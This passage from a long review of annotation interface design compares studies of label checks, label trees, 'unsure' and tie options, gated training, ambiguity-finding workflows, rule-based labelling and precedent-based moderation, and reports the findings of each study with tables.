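| Both | 96.6% | 96.4% |

The checks alone had no statistically significant effect. With both aids, the error rate fell from 5.7% to 3.4% when annotators labeled from scratch and from 5.5% to 3.6% when they were given suggested labels. Both improvements were statistically significant.

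Mikulová and colleagues attribute the weak result for the checks to the small number of rules available at the time. Another possible reason is that a check can report a conflict without showing how to resolve it. In "The cake will be auctioned at a charity event in December", an annotator might attach "in December" to "event" but label it an adverbial. Either changing the label to "attribute" or attaching the phrase to "auctioned" would satisfy the check. The second layer may help because it shows what "in December" describes.

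Each condition had its own texts, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gain, although the researchers matched the texts for length and structure. The people who set the guidelines also produced the gold labels by comparing the four annotators' versions of each text and settling the differences, so a mistake that all four made would count as correct.

Suggested labels saved time without reducing accuracy. In the three conditions with aids, the annotators spent a total of 1,629 minutes with suggested labels and 2,193 without them. When they had no other aids, suggested labels also raised agreement (kappa) for the full labels from 0.96 to 0.98, but accuracy hardly changed. The annotators probably agreed more because they started from the same suggestions.

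### Six ways to present a label tree

*Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations* (Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang, 2023) compared six interface designs for labelling text with a tree of concerns about vaccines. The tree has five general concerns, such as "health risks", which divide into 19 specific ones, such as "harmful ingredients". Crowd workers labelled 200 passages from anti-vaccination websites, and each worker used only one design. Workers produced three sets of labels with each design, for the same total budget per design.

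The three researchers agreed on the correct labels beforehand and used them to calculate precision, the share of the workers' labels that were right, and recall, the share of the right labels that workers found. They combined the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages across the labels for individual workers' answers:

| Design | Precision | Recall | F1 |
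|---|---|---|---|
| One worker sees a flat list of specific concerns | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| One worker sees the whole tree | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Each worker sees a random group of specific concerns | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Each worker sees a group of related concerns | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Each worker sees one general concern, then its specific ones | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| One worker picks general concerns, then others label only those branches | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

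The clearest result is that keeping related labels together raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.50. Annotators may find it easier to decide whether a passage criticises the quality of vaccine research when the label "too little research" is on the same screen.

The evidence that the tree beats a flat list is weaker. Only seven people used the whole tree and ten used the flat list. When Stureborg and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the passages and other factors, the two designs had almost the same advantage over random groups (0.08 and 0.07). The tree may still help with hard cases. Both designs scored 0.58 on labels the researchers agreed on immediately, but the tree scored 0.40 higher on labels they settled only after discussion.

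With a majority vote among three workers, the whole-tree design had the highest F1 of all, 0.70, and the gaps between designs shrank. A project that already pays for three labels per item therefore has less to gain from the choice of design.

These results don't isolate the effect of forbidding invalid combinations. The whole-tree screen prevented workers from choosing a specific concern without its general one, but the researchers corrected such conflicts in the other designs before scoring them. The differences must come from something else, such as how the labels were grouped or which passages workers saw.

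Because the budget was fixed, workers also received about 22 cents per passage if they saw all the labels, but only about 4 cents if they saw one group. Those who saw all the labels may have been more careful because they were paid more. If every reading of a passage cost 10 cents instead, the researchers estimate that labelling 10,000 passages would cost less than $2,000 with one worker per passage, less than $3,000 in two stages, and $5,000 to $8,000 with a different worker for each group. They did not test asking about one label at a time because it would cost 8.8 times as much as the two-stage design.

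### Forcing a yes or no to every question

An empty tick box can mean that the annotator rejected a label or never considered it. Requiring a "yes" or "no" for each label should remove this ambiguity. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues tried this with household-activity videos that averaged 30 seconds. Workers answered 26 questions about each video, such as whether someone was handling a book. A "yes" brought up more specific choices, such as opening or closing the book.

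| 100 videos | Tick what applies | Answer every question |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 63.3% | 55.7% |
| Precision | 88.8% | 84.6% |
| Minutes per video | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Forced answers took 38% longer and were less accurate. Sigurdsson and colleagues conclude that workers were already trying hard and that it is better for them to concentrate on the video and skim the questions. This may not apply to short texts with few labels. In the tweet experiment described earlier, annotators used each of the two labels more often when it had its own screen than when both were in one list of tick boxes, although that study could not show which labels were right.

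For long lists, asking more people worked better than asking each person for more answers. The researchers showed three workers all 52 questions at once, had them tick those that applied, and counted an activity as present if any of them ticked it. This found 76.7% of the activities in 3.8 minutes of work per video, with a precision of 83.8%. Asking one question at a time found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes, with a precision of 83.0%.

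### The gaps that AnnoABSA closes

Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *AnnoABSA*, present a tool for labelling opinions about particular features of a product or service. In "It was really delicious, but the waiter was way too slow", annotators record two opinions:

| Feature named in the text | Category | Words expressing the opinion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Food quality | "delicious" | Positive |
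| "waiter" | Service speed | "way too slow" | Negative |

Researchers had previously used the general tools Label Studio, INCEpTION and BRAT for this task. According to Hellwig and colleagues, none of them forces annotators to complete every part of an opinion, so someone can mark "waiter" and forget to add a category or sentiment. AnnoABSA requires every part the project has chosen. Categories and sentiments come from closed lists, and marked words must appear in the text. The tool can also extend selections to whole words, though managers can turn this off.

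Restrictions must also allow every valid label. The older tools don't let annotators record an unlimited number of opinions about features that the text doesn't name, such as the food in the example. AnnoABSA lets annotators mark the feature as unnamed and add as many opinions as they need.

Nobody has yet shown that these checks improve the labels. The tool's only user test measured the time saved by suggestions from a language model. Eight experienced annotators labelled 50 restaurant reviews with suggestions and 50 without, averaging 24.2 seconds per review with suggestions and 34.8 without. Both conditions included the checks, and the researchers did not measure accuracy or how often people leave opinions incomplete in the older tools.

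### How a restriction can hide an error

Restricting the choices to valid labels can hide problems if annotators have no way to skip an item. Suppose an annotator receives a message in a language they can't read. In a spreadsheet, they might type "?", which a manager could find by sorting the column. If the screen has only two buttons, "complaint" and "not a complaint", they have to guess, and a wrong guess looks like any other label.

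For the same reason, a fall in invalid labels is poor evidence of better data. Closed lists eliminate invalid entries even when annotators choose the wrong valid label. In the ultrasound trial described earlier, the new tool prevented serious entry errors, but the share of correct labels hardly changed. Researchers could measure the hidden errors directly by giving matched groups the same items, one group on an unrestricted screen and the other on a restricted one, and comparing both sets of labels with gold labels, but none of the studies above did this.

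In a tree, an early mistake can also hide the right answer. An annotator who labels a sarcastic message "not a complaint" never sees the topic "lost data". In the vaccine study's two-stage design, first-stage workers found only 39% to 57% of the passages that raised each general concern. If they missed "health risks" in a passage, nobody in the second stage checked it for harmful ingredients.

The design's leading F1 score of 0.56 seems to leave out most of this damage. Its scores for specific concerns match those the researchers report for passages that reached the second stage, so labels hidden by a first-stage mistake apparently did not count as misses. Workers found about 72% of the specific concerns in those passages. If one first-stage worker decided which branches to open, the whole process would find only about a third of all specific concerns (0.47 × 0.72 = 0.34).

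Asking about one general concern at a time reduced these early misses. Workers then found 63% to 87% of the passages for each concern, but precision fell from a range of 42–87% to 16–72%. This trade-off can be worthwhile in a tree, because a mistaken "no" ends the questioning, while a mistaken "yes" leads to further questions where the annotator can still reject every specific concern. However, annotators have to read more, and some false labels remain at the top level.

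### "Unsure" and a button for faulty items

Many hidden errors come from annotators who notice a problem but have no way to record it. An "unsure" button lets them report doubt about their own answer, and a report button lets them flag a faulty item.

In *URDUMMLU*, Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) let annotators choose "unsure" or report a question while building a test of language models from Urdu exam questions that had no answer key. Two annotators answered each multiple-choice question. The guidelines told them to choose "unsure" if about a minute of searching did not settle the answer, if several options remained equally plausible, or if the question needed specialist knowledge. They were to report questions with no correct option, more than one correct option, unclear wording, a missing picture or unsuitable content. In one physics question, for example, faulty text recognition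 had removed the superscripts and made every option wrong.

The project kept a question only if both annotators chose the same answer and neither used either button:

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 14,459 | 82.3% |
| Different answers | 1,611 | 9.2% |
| Reported as faulty | 1,247 | 7.1% |
| Marked "unsure" | 243 | 1.4% |
| Only one annotation | 5 | under 0.1% |

The project therefore lost 1,490 questions, or 8.5% of the total, to the two buttons. Without the buttons, annotators would have had to guess. If both annotators had guessed at random among the four options on all of these questions, they would have agreed on about 370, which would have entered the test as gold items.

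Tabassum and colleagues lost the 8.5% because they strictly removed any question that even one annotator doubted. They could have sent doubtful questions to a specialist, which would have cost money but saved some of them. Discarding them may also make a dataset easier than the material it represents, because people are more often unsure about hard questions than easy ones.

An "unsure" button might also tempt people to avoid effort. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research to argue that the button doesn't do this, and that "unsure" answers identify ambiguous items. In that project, 480 people answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits that an image might show. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) cites a 2015 experiment in which the option improved label quality, and works out mathematically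 when the option also reduces costs. Annotators who skip every tedious item would still be a problem, so managers should compare how often each person uses the button.

### "None of these"

A "none of these" option lets annotators report that no label fits an item. An annotator who is certain that a photograph shows a kayak can choose it when the label set includes "canoe" but not "kayak". Managers can then add the missing label, which they wouldn't know to do if the annotator had chosen "canoe" or "unsure".

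Annotators may be reluctant to choose a negative answer. When Sigurdsson and colleagues asked only one question per video, most of the correct answers were "no", and workers said they worried about giving only negative answers. Over 52 questions, they answered "yes" an average of 5.36 times when they saw one question at a time, but 3.62 times when they saw all the questions together. Similarly, workers in the vaccine study applied 1.5 labels per passage when they saw the labels in small groups and 0.9 when they saw all of them.

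A partial remedy is to mix in questions whose answer is known to be "yes". In a version with three questions per video, Sigurdsson and colleagues added enough of these to make about a third of the answers positive. Recall rose from 53.2% to 57.9% and precision from 79.0% to 81.3%. The extra questions raised the total from 52 to 78, but the time spent on the original ones fell from 4.6 to 3.6 minutes per video.

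### Ties

When annotators compare two answers, a tie option keeps them from inventing a preference. *Amulet* (2025) found pairs in Anthropic's preference data that nobody could reasonably rank, such as "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!", and calls for a tie label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that a tie also differs from a split vote, because people who all choose "tie" agree in having no preference, while people who choose opposite answers disagree.

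People don't seem to routinely choose ties to avoid making a decision. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models. The rate rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where ties make the most sense.

Language models used as judges can behave very differently. *GenArena* (2026) had a model compare generated images and offered it a tie option. The model chose a tie for nearly 40% of the pairs where people saw a clear winner. On those clear pairs, it matched people's choices 54.9% of the time with the tie option and 83.9% without it. The result is a reason to be careful with automated judges, but it doesn't show that human annotators would overuse ties.

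In a simulation, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that forced choices add noise without favouring either side if undecided people pick at random. If they instead go by their single most important priority, a model that learns from their choices gives that priority too much weight. The average harm to the model's later decisions was small in both cases.

The wording of the option matters too. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) offered "Tie" for equally good answers and a separate "Both bad / cannot judge". This separates good pairs from bad ones, but the second label combines two situations that need different responses. A judgement that both answers are bad is useful, whereas an item that can't be judged needs repair.

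### Several candidate labels

Someone who hesitates between two labels knows more than either "unsure" or a single guess would record. Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez (2018), in *Candidate labeling for crowd learning*, propose letting annotators select every label they consider plausible. Each annotator has one vote, which the selected labels share equally:

score of a label = sum of 1 / (number of labels selected), over the annotators who selected it

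Suppose three annotators label the topic of a message about lost photos. One selects "lost data" and "design", another "lost data" and "billing", and the third "lost data" and "account access". Each selection counts for half a point, so "lost data" scores 1.5 and the other topics score 0.5 each. If the annotators could choose only one topic, each might have picked a different wrong one.

In simulations based on a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, the error rate with four moderately hesitant annotators fell from 37.7% when each could give only one label to 14.1% when each could give up to three. Eight annotators limited to one label had an error rate of 19.2%, so letting annotators express doubt by giving several labels reduced error more than doubling their number did.

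The benefit is probably smaller with real annotators than with the simulated ones. When limited to one label, the simulated annotators drew it at random in proportion to their preferences. An annotator who leaned 60% towards "A" and 40% towards "B" would answer "B" 40% of the time, while a real person might always choose "A". The method can also fail when everyone hesitates between the same two labels, because both get the same score and the program picks one at random.

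It is unclear whether selecting several labels takes longer than selecting one. Beñaran-Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which people answered faster with tick boxes than when they had to choose one option, but had not yet tested their own method on real annotators.

When a question has more than one acceptable answer, letting annotators select several labels is useful even if they aren't hesitant. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that forcing one choice can lose information even if nobody makes a mistake. If half the annotators choose answer A and half choose B, everyone may accept both answers, or each half may reject the other's choice. Only a form that lets annotators select both answers can distinguish the two cases.

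## Guidelines and training inside the interface

A screen that offers only valid labels still leaves annotators to work out which one is right. The guidelines should settle that, and a project can build them into the interface in three ways:

| Guidance | What annotators do | What the project learns |
|---|---|---|
| On request | Open a definition or ask a question when unsure | Little, unless the software records what they open |
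| Before work starts | Pass a tutorial or quiz | Whether they understood the tested rules at the start |
| With each label | Name the rule or earlier case behind the label | Which rule they thought applied |

Several trials of such guidance report large gains in accuracy. Most changed more than one thing at once, so the cause of the gain is often unclear.

### Guidance on request

CAL, the tool for labelling conversations, keeps definitions and optional yes/no questions beside the labels. Tseng and colleagues recommend putting the guidelines inside the labelling tool for every kind of workforce, with a summary and representative examples next to each item if they are long. Annotators who save their own copies may keep following a rule that managers have since changed. The advice comes from experienced managers, who did not test it.

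Annotators look for help only when they realise they need it. An annotator who wrongly believes that a complaint must ask for a remedy, for example, sees no reason to reread the definition. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) reports that two annotators with ordinary guidelines consulted them mainly for difficult sentences and otherwise relied on their own criteria.

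The guidelines may also fail to answer an annotator's question. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022) cites a review of 56 crowdsourced tasks in which the instructions were incomplete for 12, unrelated for two and vague for one. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which 31.6% said that difficulty understanding a task affected how much effort they made. For confusing questions about sentiment or opinion, workers most often wanted to know the purpose of the question (69.1%), while 50.0% wanted more context.

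Some projects let annotators ask a person questions about the task. The nine annotators for *PAM* (2025), who rated whether chatbot answers complied with written policies, could get clarifications through a messaging channel throughout the work. Tseng and colleagues advise limiting live questions when a project measures quality with gold items or agreement between annotators, since the answers could influence the labels being checked.

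A closer feedback loop may also make annotators' work less varied. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared an internal and an external group who wrote conversations for testing chatbots. The group with the closer feedback loop produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. The groups also differed in other ways, so the study can't show that feedback alone caused these results.

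A chatbot could answer questions about the guidelines more cheaply than a person, but if it misread a rule, it could pass the same mistake to every annotator who asked about it. A trial would therefore need to measure accuracy as well as satisfaction. *CALICO* (2026) presents a related tool that uses a language model to draft labels from the guidelines for people to inspect. Its evaluation compared the model's labels with those two people had already given the same material, but it included no live users, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps annotators.

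### Gated Instruction

In *Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction*, Liu, Soderland and colleagues (2016) made crowd workers learn the rules before they could start. The workers read sentences that mentioned a person and a place, and recorded whether each sentence directly stated the person's nationality or that the person was born, lived or died there. If a sentence said only that someone worked in Boston, the label "lived in" was wrong, even though the person probably did live there. Even careful workers could easily break this rule without training.

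The procedure, called Gated Instruction, has three phases:

1. **Tutorial.** Workers read the definitions and label practice sentences. The software corrects each mistake immediately and explains the right answer. Workers can't continue until they have fixed every error.
2. **Screening.** Workers label five gold items that look like ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues picked items that people tend to get wrong if they have misunderstood the rules. Workers see the right answers to any they miss, and the software removes those who fail a majority.
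3. **Continued checks.** Workers label sentences in batches of 20. The second, fourth and eighth batches contain five more gold items each, this time without corrections. To stay in the task, workers must get at least 80% of their latest ten gold items right.

Workers could open the definitions at any time. After each batch, they saw their results on the gold items and their earnings.

Liu and colleagues used Gated Instruction to relabel 10,000 sentences from an earlier crowdsourcing project. Two of them then checked both sets of labels on a random sample of 200 sentences. Precision rose from 0.50 in the earlier project to 0.77 with Gated Instruction, recall from 0.70 to 0.78, and F1, which combines the two, from 0.58 to 0.77.

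### What the better labels did for a model

The labels were meant to train an extractor, a program that finds such relations in text. Liu and colleagues already had 700,000 automatic labels, made by matching sentences against a database of facts. Many of these were wrong. If the database records that Nicolas Sarkozy was born in Paris, for example, the method labels every sentence that mentions both as evidence of his birthplace. The researchers added different sets of human labels and measured the extractor's precision, recall and F1 on separate sentences:

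| Labels added to the automatic ones | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 from the earlier project | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| The same 10,000 sentences with Gated Instruction | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 random sentences with Gated Instruction | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 random sentences with Gated Instruction | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.60 came from adding 20,000 human labels, and 20,000 labels collected in the ordinary way would also have produced some gain. The comparison on the same sentences better isolates the effect of the new procedure, and in that comparison F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.47. The gap was larger (0.31 versus 0.40) when Liu and colleagues trained a simpler extractor on the human labels alone.

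Even in these comparisons, the two projects handled disagreement between workers differently. The earlier project took the majority of five labels per sentence, while Liu and colleagues collected two and kept only the sentences on which both workers agreed. Dropping the disputed sentences probably removed some errors.

Better labels can also save money. In a further test with a fixed budget, an extractor learned more from single Gated Instruction labels on many sentences than from majority-vote labels on fewer sentences.

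### Teaching and screening

Gated Instruction both teaches workers and removes weak ones, but Liu and colleagues did not test either part alone. The five screening items also teach, because workers see the right answers to those they miss. The tutorial may also drive away people who are unwilling to make an effort.

Stricter screening could explain much of the gain. The earlier project put two gold items in every set of 15, threw out sets in which both answers were wrong, and rejected workers who failed the check in more than a third of their sets. A worker who gets 60% of gold items right would miss both in only 16% of sets, and so would have stayed if failing the check meant missing both. Under Gated Instruction, the same worker would have a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten right.

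Another earlier project offers some evidence that teaching matters too. It also required workers to get 80% of gold items right, but Liu and colleagues calculated an F1 of only 0.24 for its labels. They argue that without a tutorial, many poor workers pass gold tests by accident. The comparison is weak, however, because that project used different sentences and probably easier gold items.

An experiment could separate the effect of teaching workers from the effect of removing weak ones. Researchers could give the tutorial to a random half of the workers and let everyone finish the task. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would show the effect of teaching. Researchers could then remove workers who fall below the same gold threshold in both groups, and the change in each group's accuracy would show the effect of removing them.

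More recent projects also use such gates, mostly without testing what they contribute. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), annotators completed a tutorial and had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. The researchers also checked each person's agreement and working time after every batch, and had other people redo about 360 responses. In *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, workers had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and the project excluded anyone who agreed with experts on less than 30% of the hidden test items. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators had to spend at least three minutes on the guidelines page, which is a much weaker gate because it does not test whether they understood the guidelines.

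A screening quiz also depends on clear instructions. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, imagine researchers whose only instruction is to give labels that "represent a good output from a chatbot". Even the best annotators would have to guess what the researchers wanted. Zhu and Rzeszotarski argue that researchers tend to blame annotators for such failures and look for better workers when they should revise the task. A quiz would make this worse, because it would select the annotators who happened to guess as the researchers did and leave the instruction vague.

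### Find-Resolve-Label

Requesters (the people who commission the labels) can't write rules for cases they haven't thought of, so Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked crowd workers to look for unclear cases before labelling began. In the first stage, "find", workers read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the web for images that make it hard to answer, and name the difficulty in a few words, such as "toy dog". In the second stage, "resolve", the requester marks some of these images "yes" or "no". In the third stage, "label", other workers see these rulings with the instructions.

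Workers found cases that the researchers had missed. One submitted a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also means a small breed. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see what others had already found, 14 of 15 submissions were valid, compared with nine of 15 when they couldn't.

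To test the rulings, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions and gave each of them two possible meanings, which made six tasks. Workers saw only the question, with or without examples, and had to label images in line with the intended meaning. All tasks used the same 40 images, and nine workers completed each version. The table shows the percentage of correct labels:

| Question, and what should count as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Unclear cases as images | Unclear cases in words | Images and words |
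|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog? Real dogs | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Dog? Real dogs and similar animals | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog? Similar animals | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog? Cartoons, toys, statues and other objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Toy dog? Small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog? Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

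Average accuracy across the six tasks was 72% without examples, 78% with random ones and 89% with the unclear cases described in words. Descriptions led to higher accuracy than images in every task, perhaps because a picture of a robot dog doesn't show whether the ruling applies to robots, toys or everything that isn't alive. Adding images to the descriptions made little consistent difference.

Workers also applied rulings to related cases. In the task that counted wolves and foxes as dogs, they learned that a robot dog should be a "no" but saw no ruling on stuffed toys. Their accuracy on stuffed toys was still at least 89% with any of the three kinds of ruling, compared with 22% with random examples. Accuracy on similar animals, such as wolves and foxes, was lower, at 74% with descriptions of the unclear cases and 15% with random examples.

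With random examples, workers correctly labeled only about 42% of the ambiguous images in two of the tasks. A majority vote among nine people also gave the wrong answer, so collecting more labels would not have fixed these errors.

The gains would be smaller on ordinary data. Pradhan and colleagues filled the test with awkward images, including some that workers had found in the first stage, and the rulings directly covered many of them. Accuracy on plain photographs of dogs was already close to 100%. They also acted as the requesters, and did not compare the workflow with simply having a requester spend more time on the instructions. Still, the experiment shows that a short written ruling on an unclear case can help far more than a typical example.

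Projects can use language models to find unclear cases in their own data. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* proposes that experts settle the cases that several models label differently, and add the rulings to the guidelines. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that much apparent error by both people and models came from ambiguous guidelines, and also recommends reviewing such cases instead of more random ones. Projects should leave out weak models, because they may disagree for lack of ability. The method also can't find a rule that all the models misread in the same way.

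Managers still need gold items to tell whether a revision has helped. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* cites a study in which 20 people repeatedly rewrote a model's labelling instructions without any correct labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only nine had improved the model's accuracy.

### How examples steer annotators

Examples can also narrow what people produce. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets, most of which crowd workers had built by writing questions for language models to answer. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same wording pattern, as did about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one set of questions about how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions. The workers could have used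 other wording, such as "What is the duration of...?"

The pattern might simply be the natural way to ask, so Parmar and colleagues ran a small test. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the datasets from instructions with and without examples:

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that used "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Questions about references in a text that used "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

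The examples clearly had an effect, though "how long" was common even without them. This bias can make a model look better than it is. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 on six of the datasets. The smaller model averaged an F1 of about 53 (out of 100) on test questions that followed the pattern and about 48 on the rest. The gap was only 1.4 points for the larger model, so it may be smaller still for today's much larger models. On a seventh dataset they used a different model, which did slightly better on the questions that broke the pattern.

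These findings concern people who write data. Annotators who choose labels can't copy an example's wording into the dataset, but they can take the examples as the limits of a category. If every example of a complaint mentions a refund, they may overlook complaints that don't. This may have happened in one of the six tasks in the dog experiment, where accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.4% with random examples, although such a small drop could be due to chance.

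Even random examples raised accuracy in the other five labelling tasks, so leaving examples out would be a poor solution for this kind of work. Workers also want examples. One respondent to the Mechanical Turk survey complained that requesters "only provide super basic, obvious examples".

Parmar and colleagues recommend many varied examples, and suggest drawing a different random selection for each annotator from a pool that grows during the project. They did not test this. Their data suggest that adding more examples won't help by itself, because the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many examples. One of these datasets had 18 examples, and the pattern appeared in 72% of them and in 85% of the training questions. They also cite projects that gave writers very little information, to leave more to their imagination, and projects that gave writers live feedback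 on biases in their text. Managers can at least count recurring word patterns as data comes in and change the examples if one pattern dominates.

### Guideline-centred annotation

A label normally doesn't show which rule the annotator applied. Ruggeri and colleagues propose recording the rule instead. Annotators see a numbered list of rules but not the labels, and select every rule that fits the item. A table written by the project's managers then converts the rules into labels:

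label = r(h(item))

Here h(item) is the set of rules that the annotator selected, and r is the conversion table. The software company could use four rules, and could convert them in two ways depending on what it means by a complaint:

| Rule | If any dissatisfaction counts | If only requests for a remedy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The writer is unhappy with the product | Complaint | Not a complaint |
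| 2. The writer asks the company to fix a problem | Complaint | Complaint |
| 3. The writer praises the product | Not a complaint | Not a complaint |
| 4. The writer only wants information | Not a complaint | Not a complaint |

An annotator who reads "Great, the update deleted my photos again" selects rule 1, which the first conversion turns into "complaint". If another annotator selects rule 3, the manager can see that this person took "Great" literally. An ordinary record would contain only "not a complaint", which could also mean that the annotator misunderstood the definition. If the company later decides to count only requests for a remedy, it can switch to the second conversion without having the messages labeled again. The table also needs a way to settle conflicts between rules, since one message can contain both praise and a request.

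Ruggeri and colleagues compared this method with ordinary labelling on 200 sentences from news articles. Two annotators labelled each sentence "subjective" or "objective", while two others chose from 12 rules. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement introduced earlier, for two batches of 100 sentences:

| | Ordinary labelling | Selecting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
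| Agreement on rules | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

Selecting rules took two and a half times as long, and agreement was slightly lower. Each method had only one pair of annotators, so the lower agreement may reflect the people rather than the method. Ruggeri and colleagues report no measure of accuracy, so the trial can't show whether having to find a rule for every sentence made the labels more accurate.

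The method did reveal disagreements that ordinary labels would have hidden. The pair selected different rules for 115 of the 200 sentences, and in 66 of those cases the rules led to the same label. Some of these differences may be harmless, for example if two rules overlap, but others would matter if the company changed its definition.

Results for trained models were mixed. Ruggeri and colleagues used two datasets that already recorded reasons for their labels, and trained language models either to predict the label directly or to match each text to a written rule. Matching rules gave significantly better labels in two of six comparisons, gave worse labels in one, and made no clear difference in the other three. The models were much worse at finding the recorded rule than the right label. When the model correctly flagged a comment in the dataset of sexist comments, it chose the wrong rule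 more than half the time.

A simpler design asks for both a label and a rule, but Ruggeri and colleagues warn that annotators may choose the label first and then look for a rule to justify it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) describes an interface of roughly this kind. Annotators see an image beside a written policy, decide whether the image breaks it, and select the violated category if they answer "unsafe". A "safe" answer requires no category, so it is quicker and could tempt a tired annotator. Even with the policy on screen, people could easily misjudge an image when a small clause changed the correct answer.

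### Past rulings shown case by case

Examples in guidelines are the same for every item. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023; conference version 2025) tested examples that software selects separately for each item, much as a lawyer looks for precedents. In the study, 35 members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 crowd workers in two groups rated how toxic posts were on a five-point scale.

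In one version of the interface, participants read the written rules and ticked those that applied. In the other, they saw the 15 most similar past cases and the decision in each, then marked which were real precedents for the new case. They then gave their own verdict, and the software also calculated a "binding" one from the decisions in the cases they had marked. Chen and Zhang counted a verdict as correct if it matched the decision already on record for that community or group.

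In four of the five groups, the binding verdicts were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate than those of people who used written rules. In the fifth, a community that judges personal conflicts, the difference was 3.3 points and could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the four gains is moderate, since each person judged only ten cases and a standard correction for testing five groups would leave at most one gain statistically significant.

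When participants gave their own verdicts after reading the same past cases, they did no better than people with written rules in the four groups where binding verdicts had helped. In the fifth group, they did better by 20 points. People may have recognised the relevant precedents but followed their own opinion. The calculation also combines many earlier decisions, which could cancel out some individual mistakes.

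The method suits a project that wants annotators to reproduce a community's judgements, since the software overrides their own opinions. But it treats every past decision as correct. If moderators have wrongly removed a kind of joke for years, annotators who correctly identify similar cases will repeat the mistake, and each new ruling will add another precedent for it.

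## Software that checks or suggests labels during the work

Software can also warn annotators after they label an item, or suggest a label beforehand. Suppose an annotator reads "Great, the update deleted my photos again" too quickly and chooses "not a complaint". A warning would give them a reason to reread the message. But if the software had suggested "not a complaint" first, they might have accepted it with even less thought.

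Warnings and suggestions therefore carry different risks:

| | Warning after the choice | Suggestion before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The software is wrong | The annotator may change a correct label, or start ignoring warnings | The annotator may accept a wrong label |
| The software misses something | A wrong label stays in the data | The annotator may not look for labels the software left out |

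### How LabelAId infers a mistake

Project Sidewalk is a website where volunteers search street photographs for features that matter to people with disabilities. They mark curb ramps (the short slopes between a sidewalk and the road), missing curb ramps, obstacles, damaged surfaces and missing sidewalks. Their most common error is marking a driveway as a curb ramp.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelAId*, added a program that estimates whether each new label is wrong. It doesn't analyse the photograph. It uses the label's location and a record of what the volunteer did, such as whether they zoomed in. The researchers built it in three steps:

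1. They wrote eight rough rules. One counts a curb ramp label on a residential street as wrong if it is far from any intersection, because driveways are often in the middle of a block. Others count zooming in, adding a description or marking a spot near other volunteers' labels as signs that a label is right.
2. Software applied the rules to about 196,000 unchecked labels. Where rules conflicted, a statistical model weighed them against each other and gave each label a probability of being correct.
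3. A small neural network learned from these probabilities. The researchers then adapted it to each of three cities with 200 expert-checked labels from that city.

The finished program correctly judged 91% of labels in Oradell, a suburb in New Jersey, but only 72% in Chicago. Chicago volunteers often reported a curb ramp as missing when it only lacked a textured strip. These labels are in plausible places, so a rule about location can't catch them. The rules about behaviour can also cause errors, because they may treat someone as careless for labelling an obvious obstacle without zooming in.

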